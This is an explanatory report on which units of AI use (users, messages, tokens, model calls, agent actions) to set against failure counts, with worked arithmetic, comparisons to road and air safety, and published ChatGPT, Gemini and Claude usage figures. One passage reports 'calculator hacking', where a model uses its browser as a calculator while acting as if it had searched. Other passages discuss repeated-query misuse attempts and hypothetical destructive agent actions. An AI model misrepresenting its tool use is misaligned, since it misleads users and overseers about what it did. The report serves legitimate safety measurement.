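# Estimating how much frontier AI systems are used: users, messages, tokens and agent actions as denominators for failure rates

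## What exposure means and why a failure rate needs it

Exposure is the amount of use during which a given failure could have occurred, counted in a stated unit over a stated period. Road safety agencies, airlines and hospitals all use some version of it, because the number of accidents alone does not show whether an activity is dangerous or merely common. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, so multiplying a rate by an exposure gives the number of failures to expect.

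Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, together with the products that companies build on them, such as ChatGPT. Developers and academics publish failure rates for these systems fairly often, but usage figures are patchier. An outsider who reads that a model misbehaves in 0.003% of its responses therefore usually cannot tell whether that means a few cases a day or many thousands.

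### The arithmetic

If each unit of use fails with probability p, and there are N units, the expected number of failures is N × p. A failure that occurs once in a million messages produces 1,000 failures in a billion messages. In a trial of 10,000 messages, the expected number is 0.01, so the testers will almost certainly not see it.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses this formula to turn test results into expected incidents, and treats it as a first approximation that assumes independent queries. The expected number can still be correct when there is some correlation between queries, as long as p is the right average for the traffic in question. Correlation mostly changes how much the actual number of incidents varies around that average. For example, a system might have no failures for months and then a thousand in an afternoon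 because of a faulty update.

An error in either factor produces a proportional error in the answer. The same paper shows how much p depends on the definition of failure. In its experiment, Gemma 3N E4B, a small open model from Google, responded 100 times to each of 90 prompts from known risk categories. The failure rate was 5,361 per 100,000 responses when only harmful answers counted as failures, and 19,504 when answers that did not clearly refuse also counted. Both rates apply only to risky prompts, so multiplying either by all of a chatbot's traffic would give a meaningless total.

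Forecasts of p can also be wrong. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed real ChatGPT conversations through OpenAI models before release to predict how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2. Even if exposure were known to be exactly 100 million responses, the predicted rate would give 1,700 cases and the measured rate 35,200.

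For some failures, a single case is too many, so the useful quantity is the chance of at least one. If each unit fails independently with probability p, all N units pass with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in a million, that chance is 63% over a million messages, 95% over three million, and practically 100% over a billion.

The failure probability p varies between queries, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give each query its own probability p_i and write the risk of at least one failure as 1 − ∏(1 − p_i), where ∏ is the product over all queries. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the largest p_i, which a small test can easily miss. They describe typical evaluation sets as having hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

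A test with no failures puts only an upper limit on the failure rate. If n independent trials all pass, the largest failure probability p that would still leave a 5% chance of that result solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to check published complication rates of zero. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without severing a bile duct can claim, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below about 1%.

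Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, apply the same reasoning to language models and calculate that a behaviour with a true rate of about 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 sampled conversations. A test of that size that finds no failures is therefore compatible with as many as 30,000 failures in a billion messages. This limit falls only in proportion to the size of the test. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the formula above, its chance of appearing is just under 10%.

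The 30,000 is an upper limit and makes a poor forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper on events that have not yet happened, warns that 95% upper bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and recommends carrying the whole range of uncertainty through instead. The resulting estimate depends a good deal on the starting assumption. If every value of p was equally plausible before the test, zero failures in 100,000 leave an average estimate of about 0.001%, or 10,000 failures in a billion. The correction that Williams and colleagues apply to their counts, (K + ½)/(N + 1) for K failures in N samples, gives half that.

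The rule also assumes that the tester fixed n in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the chance that the next output contains a new kind of failure. It notes that a bound valid at one fixed time loses its guarantee if testers keep rechecking it while deciding whether to continue testing.

### Units in transport and medicine

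Older safety fields had to decide what to count long before AI safety did. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) divides road deaths by distance driven, and its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The pandemic shows why distance matters. US road deaths barely changed between the second quarters of 2019 and 2020, from 9,193 to 9,164, but the rate rose from 1.09 to 1.43 because Americans drove roughly a quarter less.

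Aviation mostly measures exposure in departures. *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO), reports 85 airline accidents on 38 million flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures, down from 2.6 the year before. Fatal accidents fell even faster, from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. Whether 2025 was better than 2024 depends on whether one counts accidents or deaths, because deaths rose from 296 to 387, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. One crash at Ahmedabad accounted for 260 of the 2025 deaths.

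The accident rate also depends on who does the counting. The airlines' trade body, IATA, found 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights in the same year, or 1.32 per million, and Airways reports that IATA's count of fatal accidents rose from seven to eight. The two denominators are nearly equal, so most of the gap must come from which events each body includes in the numerator.

Flight hours are the usual alternative to departures, and using them can change how airlines rank. If two airlines each have one accident per million departures, but one flies ten-hour routes and the other one-hour routes, the first has 0.1 accidents per million hours and the second has 1. The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing modes of travel. In British figures for 1990 to 2000, air travel had 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres and cars had 3.1, so flying looks about 60 times safer. Per billion journeys,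 however, air travel had 117 deaths and cars had 40.

In medicine, the denominator is the number of patients or operations when the risk comes with a single event, such as surgery. When the risk builds up over a hospital stay, the denominator is often the number of patient-days (one patient in hospital for one day). If two wards each admit 1,000 patients and record 10 infections, both have a rate of 1% per patient. But if patients stay two days in the first ward and ten in the second, the rates are 5 and 1 infections per 1,000 patient-days.

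### From a person to a token

AI use can be measured in more units than driving, and they nest. A person holds one or more accounts. An account contains conversations, and a conversation contains messages, each a single input from the user. A message triggers at least one model call, which is one request to the model and its response. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are fragments roughly the size of a short word. If the product is an agent, some calls also lead to agent actions, which are steps such as running a command or querying a website, usually through a tool call.

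The numbers grow quickly down this chain. In the stress-testing experiments described above, one call took about 600 tokens of input and 300 of output. Williams and colleagues write that a typical agent task can involve hundreds of tool calls. The table shows one week of use by an invented group of 1,000 people, with six failures. It assumes 1.2 accounts per person, five conversations per account, four messages per conversation and 900 tokens per call. Of the 24,000 messages, 100 each start an agent run with 200 actions and 201 model calls, and the rest take one call each.

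| Unit | Amount in the week | Six failures as a rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1 in 167, if six different people met them |
| Accounts | 1,200 | 1 in 200, on the same condition |
| Conversations | 6,000 | 1 in 1,000, if each fell in a different one |
| Messages | 24,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Model calls | 44,000 | 1 in 7,333 |
| Tokens | 39.6 million | 1 in 6.6 million |
| Agent actions | 20,000 | 1 in 3,333, if all six were agent actions |

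All seven rates describe the same six events. The agent runs make up 0.4% of the messages but 46% of the model calls, so a shift of a few users towards agents could nearly double the number of model calls while barely changing the number of messages. The best unit depends on where in the chain the failure arises.

Converting a failure rate from a smaller unit to a larger one, such as from messages to users, requires knowing how failures cluster. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports possible signs of psychosis or mania for 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. These are signs in what users wrote, not failures of the model, but the arithmetic is the same. One such message is enough for a user to be counted, however many harmless ones they also send, so the share of users is higher than the share of messages. Gizmodo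 converted the shares into about 560,000 people and 1.8 million messages a week, or about three messages per person. OpenAI's figures for suicidal thinking, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, are less comparable with each other because the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

Changing the unit can even reverse the ranking of two models. In OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of o3's claims are incorrect, against 12.9% of GPT-4o's, but 22.0% of o3's responses contain at least one major incorrect claim, against 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Only the response measure accounts for severity, so the change of unit may not explain the whole reversal. The o3 responses averaged 7.7 correct claims, which implies nearly nine claims in total. If errors were independent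 across claims and all were major, about 70% of responses would contain one. The actual figure is only 22%, presumably because many errors are minor and the major ones tend to occur in the same responses.

### Days, weeks, months and totals

Companies usually report people as active users, meaning accounts or people that appear at least once in a day, a week or a month. Each company sets its own rule for who counts. The daily, weekly and monthly counts can differ severalfold for the same service. For example, a service might have 100 people who come every day, 700 who come once a week and 2,800 who come once every four weeks. If visits are spread evenly, it has 300 daily users, 1,500 weekly users and 3,600 users over the four weeks.

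These user counts can't be summed over time, because the same person may be counted in several periods. Four weekly counts of 1,500 sum to 6,000, although only 3,600 different people visited in those four weeks. Message counts can be summed. If everyone sends ten messages on each day they visit, the service handles 3,000 messages a day and 84,000 in four weeks. Multiplying ten messages a day by 28 days and by the 3,600 monthly users would give about a million, twelve times the actual number.

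A user count or a daily message count is measured around one date, whereas the exposure behind a tally of failures is a total over the whole period in which those failures could occur. Similarly, the share of users affected over a year cannot be calculated from a weekly share alone, because it depends on how often the same people are counted again. If 0.15% of a fixed population of users show some sign each week, the share over a year is still 0.15% if they are always the same people, but reaches 7.8% if they are different people every week.

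### Why the public record is hard to use

Companies choose which unit to publish, over what period and on what date, and these choices rarely match what a failure rate requires. OpenAI's Signals report gives each age group's share of messages and ranks countries by messages per head, which shows who uses ChatGPT but supplies no denominator. Williams and colleagues publish failure rates, but for a filtered part of ChatGPT's traffic that excludes business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attachments and all use through OpenAI's API. A total that includes those uses is the wrong exposure for their rates. Definitions also change, and OpenAI warned alongside its 2025 mental health figures that later measurements might not be comparable. Outsiders can seldom fix these problems because, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge, labs usually cannot share private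 user conversations with them. They have to combine a rate from one disclosure with a volume from another, as Gizmodo did when it reached its figure of 560,000 people by assuming that OpenAI's own user count was correct.

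## Choosing the unit of exposure that fits the failure

A failure rate has to use the same unit as the amount of use it is multiplied by, and for many failures the right unit is not a user, a message or a token. Choosing a unit that fits the failure takes four steps.

1. Name the failure narrowly enough that two people reading the same records would count the same cases. This is harder than it sounds. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time.
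2. Find the event at which the failure can occur, meaning the point where it either happens or does not. For a wrong answer this is the answer, and for a deleted database it is the command.
3. Count those events over the period in question, leaving out all use in which the failure could not happen. What remains is the at-risk exposure.
4. Ask whether the events are independent. If one failure makes the next more likely, or a single cause lies behind many of them, there are fewer independent trials than the count suggests.

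### Five failures and their events

A false statement can occur in any answer that makes factual claims. The number of messages approximates the number of answers, because a chat assistant normally gives one answer to each message. But if the failure is a false statement about health, most messages are irrelevant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users of ChatGPT's consumer plans in July 2025. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 5% of ChatGPT messages are about healthcare, which would be about 0.9 billion of that total. If one health answer in 1,000 contained a false statement, there would be 900,000 such answers a week. Applying the same rate to all 18 billion messages would give 18 million. OpenAI's document also mentions "billions" of health messages a week. At a share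 of just over 5%, even 2 billion would require a total of about 40 billion messages, so either traffic had more than doubled in six months or one of the two figures is imprecise.

False answers are often not independent, because many people ask the same question. If a model has learned the wrong dose for a medicine and 10,000 people ask about it, the 10,000 wrong answers all come from one error.

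When harmful advice builds up over a long conversation, the failure can't be assigned to a single message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something different after earlier signs of distress, and that some risks emerge only across separate conversations. The unit of exposure is therefore the whole conversation or, if the harm spans several, one person's use over some weeks. Conversation length also matters, because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in extended conversations, as THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) reported.

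Suppose a service has 990,000 conversations of three messages and 10,000 conversations of 100 messages. The failure occurs in one in 1,000 long conversations and never in short ones, so there are 10 failures in 3.97 million messages, or one in 397,000. If the number of short conversations doubles, the per-message rate falls to one in 694,000, although the failure is still just as common in long conversations.

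Converting messages into conversations is not simple either, because conversation length varies by task. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), an analysis of conversations from the public WildChat collection, found an average of 3.13 turns (a message and its reply) in conversations about tutoring or health, 1.35 in translation and 1.05 in greetings. A million messages would make about 320,000 tutoring conversations or 740,000 translation conversations. These averages are also little help in estimating how many conversations reach 100 messages.

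The way failures are counted can also distort the rate. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for emotional cues in chats, and in part of the study they marked a whole conversation as positive if any one message was. They warn that this can produce more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, this rule would mark 3% of harmless three-message conversations as positive and 63% of harmless 100-message conversations.

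For misuse, the event to count is an attempt to get help with something the model should refuse, so ordinary use adds nothing to exposure. Jones and colleagues found that a query the model usually refuses can sometimes produce useful instructions if someone repeats it often enough. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 300 tries have a 95% chance of at least one success. The expected number of successes is 3,000 whether 1,000 attackers try 300 times each or one attacker tries 300,000 times, but about 950 people obtain the instructions in the first case and only one does in the second. The number of attackers is therefore the better unit for harm that depends on how many people obtain the instructions.

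An agent can take a destructive action only when it runs a command that can delete, overwrite, send or pay for something. If an agent takes 200 actions in a run and 190 only read files or search the web, the at-risk exposure is the other 10 actions. A rate per run is also usable, as long as nobody multiplies it by a number of actions. The number of runs with a failure is often closer to the number of separate mistakes than the number of failed actions is, because an agent that misunderstands its task once may delete 20 folders in a row.

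A flaw that affects all users at once is usually introduced by a change, such as a new model version or a faulty server setting, so its frequency is best measured per change. A billion messages that pass through one faulty setting count as a single trial of that setting. Calculating how many people or messages were affected is a separate step, based on the traffic during the fault and the share of that traffic the fault reached.

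Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports the shares of requests and users affected by a routing error that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers in August 2025. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected also varied by platform, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

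Even a shared flaw may reach only part of the traffic, so the exposure should count only that part. Claude Code's quality dropped again in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* (2026) attributed the drop to three product changes, which affected different parts of the traffic on different schedules. The API and the model weights were unaffected, so direct API calls do not belong in the denominator for those flaws.

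The table compares these failures with the six units in which usage is usually reported. "Works" means the figure can serve as the denominator under the stated condition, "converts" means it needs a further number, and "misleads" means no single factor is likely to correct it. For the flaw that affects all users, the cells cover only how many cases it causes, because the number of changes is the only suitable denominator for how often such flaws occur.

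| Unit | False statement | Harm built up over a conversation | Successful misuse | Destructive agent action | Flaw striking all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Converts: multiply by answers per user | Works if the rate is per person over the same period | Misleads: attackers are few and may hold many accounts | Misleads: many users never run an agent | Converts: multiply by the share of users affected |
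| Messages | Works if the rate is per answer | Misleads: short chats add messages but hardly any risk | Converts: multiply by the share that are attempts | Misleads: one message can lead to no actions or to hundreds | Converts: take messages during the fault, times the share affected |
| Tokens | Misleads: the total includes input and hidden reasoning | Misleads: a long document adds as much as a long conversation | Misleads: an attack can be short or long | Misleads: reading files uses tokens without this risk | Converts: divide tokens during the fault by tokens per request, then take the share affected |
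| Model calls | Converts: divide by calls per answer | Misleads: a total does not group calls by conversation | Converts: multiply by the share that are attempts | Converts: multiply by risky actions per call | Works if it covers only calls the fault could reach |
| Runs | Misleads: it leaves out ordinary chat | Misleads: it leaves out ordinary chat | Converts, for attacks that use agents: multiply by the share of malicious runs | Works if the rate is per run | Converts: take runs during the fault, times the share affected |
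| Actions | Misleads: many answers involve no action | Misleads: the harm comes through the text | Misleads: one attack can take one action or thousands | Works if it covers only actions that can change something | Converts: take actions during the fault, times the share affected |

Messages are a good denominator for chat failures but a poor one for agent failures. Tokens are the worst fit, and a token total can grow even when the number of answers doesn't.

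### OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning

In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The post gives no totals, so absolute numbers have to come from another source.

The Decoder used a base of roughly 800 million weekly users, which gives 1.2 million people a week, though the base strictly counts accounts rather than people. The 18 billion messages a week that Chatterji and colleagues counted give 9 million messages. That total dates from July, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users who sent about 26 messages each a week. If 800 million users each sent as many, the total would be 20.6 billion and the result about 10 million. The table uses the July total and adds the other two categories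 in OpenAI's post.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent (messages: also ideation and implicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

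Swapping the user and message shares for suicidal planning produces large errors. Multiplying the message share of 0.05% by 800 million users gives 400,000 people, a third of the correct 1.2 million. Multiplying the user share of 0.15% by 18 billion messages gives 27 million messages, three times the correct 9 million. Dividing 9 million by 1.2 million does not give the number of such messages per person at risk, because a person who only hints at suicidal thoughts can add to the message share without counting towards the user share.

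DIGIT, a technology news site, made a similar mistake when it reported the 0.05% as a share of conversations. If every conversation had three messages, 0.05% of messages could mean anything from 0.05% of conversations, if all three messages in each affected conversation showed signs, to 0.15%, if only one did. At 6 billion conversations a week, that is between 3 and 9 million conversations.

These figures describe what users wrote, so they measure how often a model could respond badly to a suicidal person. That exposure is 9 million messages out of 18 billion, or one in 2,000. A model that mishandled 1% of those 9 million messages would fail 90,000 times a week, but its failure rate over all messages would be only one in 200,000.

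The actual share that ChatGPT mishandles is not public. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new GPT-5 model met the company's standard in 91%. Applying the remaining 9% to 9 million weekly messages would give 810,000 failures a week, but this would not be a valid estimate. OpenAI chose the test cases because they were likely to cause bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also estimates that its updates reduced undesired responses in real traffic by 65%, but the number of failures can't be calculated from that reduction without the starting rate.

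The shares depend on an imperfect detector. OpenAI writes that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. With 18 billion messages a week, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would flag about 1.8 million, as many as the entire estimate for psychosis and mania. The estimates are also getting old. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new shares. Applying 0.15% to the newer base gives 1.35 million people, if neither users' behaviour nor the detector has changed.

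### Clustering and effective sample size

OpenAI's paired shares of users and messages also give a rough idea of how unevenly such messages are spread across users. If every user sent 26 messages a week and signs of psychosis or mania appeared at random in 0.01% of them, about 0.26% of users would show a sign each week. OpenAI's estimate is 0.07%, roughly a quarter of that. For emotional attachment, the same calculation gives 0.77%, against OpenAI's estimate of 0.15%. Some of this gap arises because some people send far more messages than others, but people in distress presumably also return to the subject. Phang and colleagues likewise found, in over 3 million ChatGPT conversations, that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional cues.

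Heavy users can make a failure rate depend strongly on whether a study averages over messages or over users. Suppose 99 people send 10 messages each and meet a failure in 0.1% of them, and one person sends 1,000 and meets a failure in 5%. The rate over all messages is 2.6%, while the average of the 100 personal rates is 0.15%. Multiplying the first rate by the 1,990 messages gives the correct total of 51 failures, while the second gives only 3. Both kinds of average appear in research on ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in which users counted in proportion to their messages and another with at most six messages per user. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, averages users' own monthly shares in one of its analyses, so that every user counts once. That is a sensible way to describe the typical user, but it does not give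 a rate that can be multiplied by total messages.

Clustering reduces how much a sample can show. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would give the same precision. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates the precision of language model tests whose questions come in groups. If n is the number of questions, s_i the score on question i, and s̄ the average score, then

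SE²_clustered = SE²_naive + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

SE is the standard error, "naive" means calculated as if all questions were independent, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores within each group are perfectly correlated, each group counts as one observation.

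Miller applied this to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test was only as precise as one with 9,622 / 3.05², or about 1,030, independent questions. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10, so grouping alone does not determine how much precision is lost. Asking a model the same question many times also creates groups, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, accounts for this by resampling whole groups instead of single answers.

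In real use, failures often cluster by user or by attacker. Anthropic's routing error clustered by user because after one request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. An attacker's attempts depend on one another because the attacker can learn from each refusal and reword the next attempt. Jones and colleagues limited their misuse forecasts to attackers who do not adapt, so an attacker who does adapt may succeed sooner than forecast.

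Clustering also lowers the chance of seeing any failure at all. If failures are independent and three are expected, the chance of seeing at least one is 95%. If they come in bursts of 30, an average of three failures means an average of 0.1 bursts, so the chance falls to about 10% and a period with no observed failures is weak evidence of safety.

The same problem affects a test with no failures. Suppose a tester samples a million messages, 100 from each of 10,000 users, and finds no failures. If the messages are independent, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 333,000. If each user's messages would either all fail or all pass, the sample amounts to 10,000 trials and the limit is one in 3,300. A sample without failures cannot show which limit is closer to the truth, so the tester has to estimate the clustering from a related failure or report both limits.

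## Users and messages of chat assistants

Chat assistants are products, such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Anthropic's Claude, that let people type or speak to an AI model. ChatGPT's use is the easiest to measure from outside the company because OpenAI has published counts of both users and messages, and its researchers have explained how they produced the counts. For its rivals, this report has only user counts.

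### What the companies have disclosed

OpenAI usually announces its user counts as round milestones. In August 2024 a spokesperson confirmed 200 million weekly active users, and Willison (2024), in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year*, remarked that such official numbers were infrequent. A year later Willison (2025) quoted Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who expected 700 million that week. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced more than 800 million in October 2025, according to WeRSM's *chatgpt hits 800 million weekly active users*. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* reported 900 million in February 2026. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists most of the milestones since 2023.

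When OpenAI first announced a billion users, on 31 July 2026, it wrote that its models reached "more than one billion active users", without saying over what period. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026), the number covered all of OpenAI's interfaces, including Codex and ChatGPT Work, a product that connects to outside applications, so ChatGPT alone may have had fewer users. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* reports that ChatGPT passed 1 billion weekly users in August and that OpenAI cited 1.2 billion by late September.

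In November, Adam Fry, ChatGPT's consumer product lead, again gave the figure of 1.2 billion in an interview with Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*. RTTNews' *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) included the same number in December. An outsider can't tell whether growth had stopped by then or OpenAI was waiting to reach the next round number before updating the figure.

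Message counts are rarer than user counts. OpenAI told Axios in July 2025 that ChatGPT handled more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, up from 1 billion in December 2024, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count*. About 330 million of them, or 13%, came from the United States. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the total to The Verge, according to TechRound. OpenAI does not seem to have published a newer total. Superlines' *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026*, which includes the August 2026 figure of a billion users, lists 2.5 billion as the latest official daily count. Weekly users have risen by about 70% since OpenAI gave that count, so any message total for late 2026 depends on an assumption about growth.

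Fry did give Kantrowitz a recent count of generated images, 1.5 billion a week, which is a good denominator for failures in those images. If one image in 100,000 broke a rule, there would be 15,000 such images a week. He also put weekly users of voice and dictation at 250 million, but that doesn't measure how much they said.

Google reported 650 million monthly users for the Gemini app in October 2025 and 1 billion users a year later. Between those dates, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* gave the app 950 million monthly users. For Meta AI, techyes' *Openai chatgpt 200 million weekly users* gives monthly and weekly counts from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. These counts date from August 2024, before the assistant reached the UK, Brazil or the EU, so they are far too old to use as a current total.

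Anthropic disclosed growth rates for Claude in early 2026. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *ChatGPT chạm mốc 900 triệu người dùng* reports that Claude's free users had grown by 60% since January and that its paying subscribers had doubled. These rates can't be used as denominators without a starting number, because 60% growth could mean a rise from 5 million to 8 million users or from 50 million to 80 million.

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Who gave it |
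|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | 100 million weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| Jun 2024 | 451 million messages a day | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Aug 2024 | 200 million weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI spokesperson, in Willison |
| Dec 2024 | 300 million weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| Dec 2024 | 1 billion messages a day | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in Digital Trends |
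| Feb 2025 | 400 million weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI, listed by IT之家 |
| Mar 2025 | 500 million weekly users | ChatGPT | Nick Turley, in Willison |
| Jun 2025 | 2.63 billion messages a day | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Chatterji and colleagues |
| Jul 2025 | More than 2.5 billion messages a day | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in Digital Trends |
| Jul 2025 | 700 million weekly users, 18 billion messages a week | ChatGPT, consumer plans | Chatterji and colleagues |
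| Oct 2025 | More than 800 million weekly users | ChatGPT | Sam Altman, in WeRSM |
| Feb 2026 | 900 million weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in eWEEK |
| 31 Jul 2026 | More than 1 billion active users | All OpenAI interfaces | OpenAI, in The Korea Times |
| Late Sep 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in The Free Press Journal |
| Nov 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users, 1.5 billion images a week | ChatGPT | Adam Fry, in Kantrowitz |
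| Dec 2026 | 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million paying | ChatGPT | OpenAI, in RTTNews |
| Oct 2025 | 650 million monthly users | Gemini app | Google |
| Jul 2026 | 950 million monthly users | Gemini app | Reported by PYMNTS |
| Oct 2026 | 1 billion users | Gemini app | Google |
| Aug 2024 | 400 million monthly and 185 million weekly users | Meta AI | Mark Zuckerberg, in techyes |
| Early 2026 | Free users up 60% since January | Claude | Anthropic, in Báo Hà Tĩnh |

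An announced user milestone is best read as a lower limit. OpenAI's announced figure for December 2024 was 300 million weekly users, but Chatterji and colleagues put the number at almost 350 million at the end of November 2024. The choice of figure affects estimated use per person, since a billion messages a day is 23 per user per week with 300 million users and 20 with 350 million.

The dates are also imprecise. News reports place the figure of 700 million weekly users anywhere from July to September 2025. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in the four months to early August, so at that pace a two-month error in the date would change the user count by about 100 million.

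### The ChatGPT usage study

Chatterji and colleagues, from OpenAI, Duke and Harvard, had an internal OpenAI dataset of how many messages each user on the Free, Plus and Pro plans had sent each day since ChatGPT launched in November 2022. They used it to calculate a total of 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, or about 25.7 per user.

They also report that users sent an average of 451 million messages a day in the week to 26 June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in the same week of 2025. The later figure equals 18.4 billion a week, which is consistent with both the 18 billion and the "more than 2.5 billion" a day that OpenAI gave Axios. All three figures come from OpenAI, so their agreement shows consistent counting but does not independently confirm the numbers.

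According to the paper, these totals are exact counts. This makes them the best public denominator for failures that can occur in any reply on a consumer plan. If each message received one reply, a failure rate of one in 100,000 replies would have meant about 26,000 failures a day in June 2025.

The average of 25.7 is a poor guide to how many messages a typical user sends. People who signed up earlier consistently send more messages than people who signed up later, and users under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults.

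The totals leave out ChatGPT's Business, Enterprise and Education plans. When OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026, it also reported more than 9 million paying business users, about 1% as many. If business users sent as many messages on average as other users, including them would raise the total by about 1%. Ten times as many messages per business user would raise it by about 10%. The totals also leave out the API, through which developers connect their own software to OpenAI's models. API traffic can't be estimated from the number of ChatGPT users, because one developer's program can make millions of model calls.

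To find out what people use ChatGPT for, the researchers drew about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Another AI model sorted these messages into categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no researcher read them. Before sampling, the team removed several groups:

- users who had opted out of having their messages used for training
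- users who gave their age as under 18
- deleted conversations
- accounts that had been deactivated or banned
- people who used ChatGPT without logging in

The total of 18 billion covers all use of the consumer plans, so multiplying it by a share from the sample assumes that the missing groups behave like everyone else. That assumption is poor for misuse, because OpenAI has presumably banned many of the worst offenders. Suppose the missing groups send 10% of all messages, and attempts at misuse make up 0.2% of their messages but only 0.01% of the rest. There would then be about 5.2 million attempts a week, but multiplying 18 billion by the sample's 0.01% gives only 1.8 million.

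Sampling one message per conversation also underrepresents long conversations, because each of their messages is less likely to be picked. If 900 conversations have one message each and 100 have nine, the long ones contain half of all messages but supply only 10% of the sample. The paper's weights keep the sample in line with total traffic over time, which would not correct for conversation length. The study found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, but the true share is higher if such conversations run longer than average.

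The shares also changed during the study. Technical help, the category that includes programming, fell from 12% of messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Programming made up 4.2% of messages over the whole period, which would be about 760 million of the 18 billion weekly messages in July 2025. If programming fell in proportion to its category, the July 2025 figure was closer to 500 million. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that some of this work moved to the API and to coding agents, so programming failures may have dropped out of the chat total without becoming less common.

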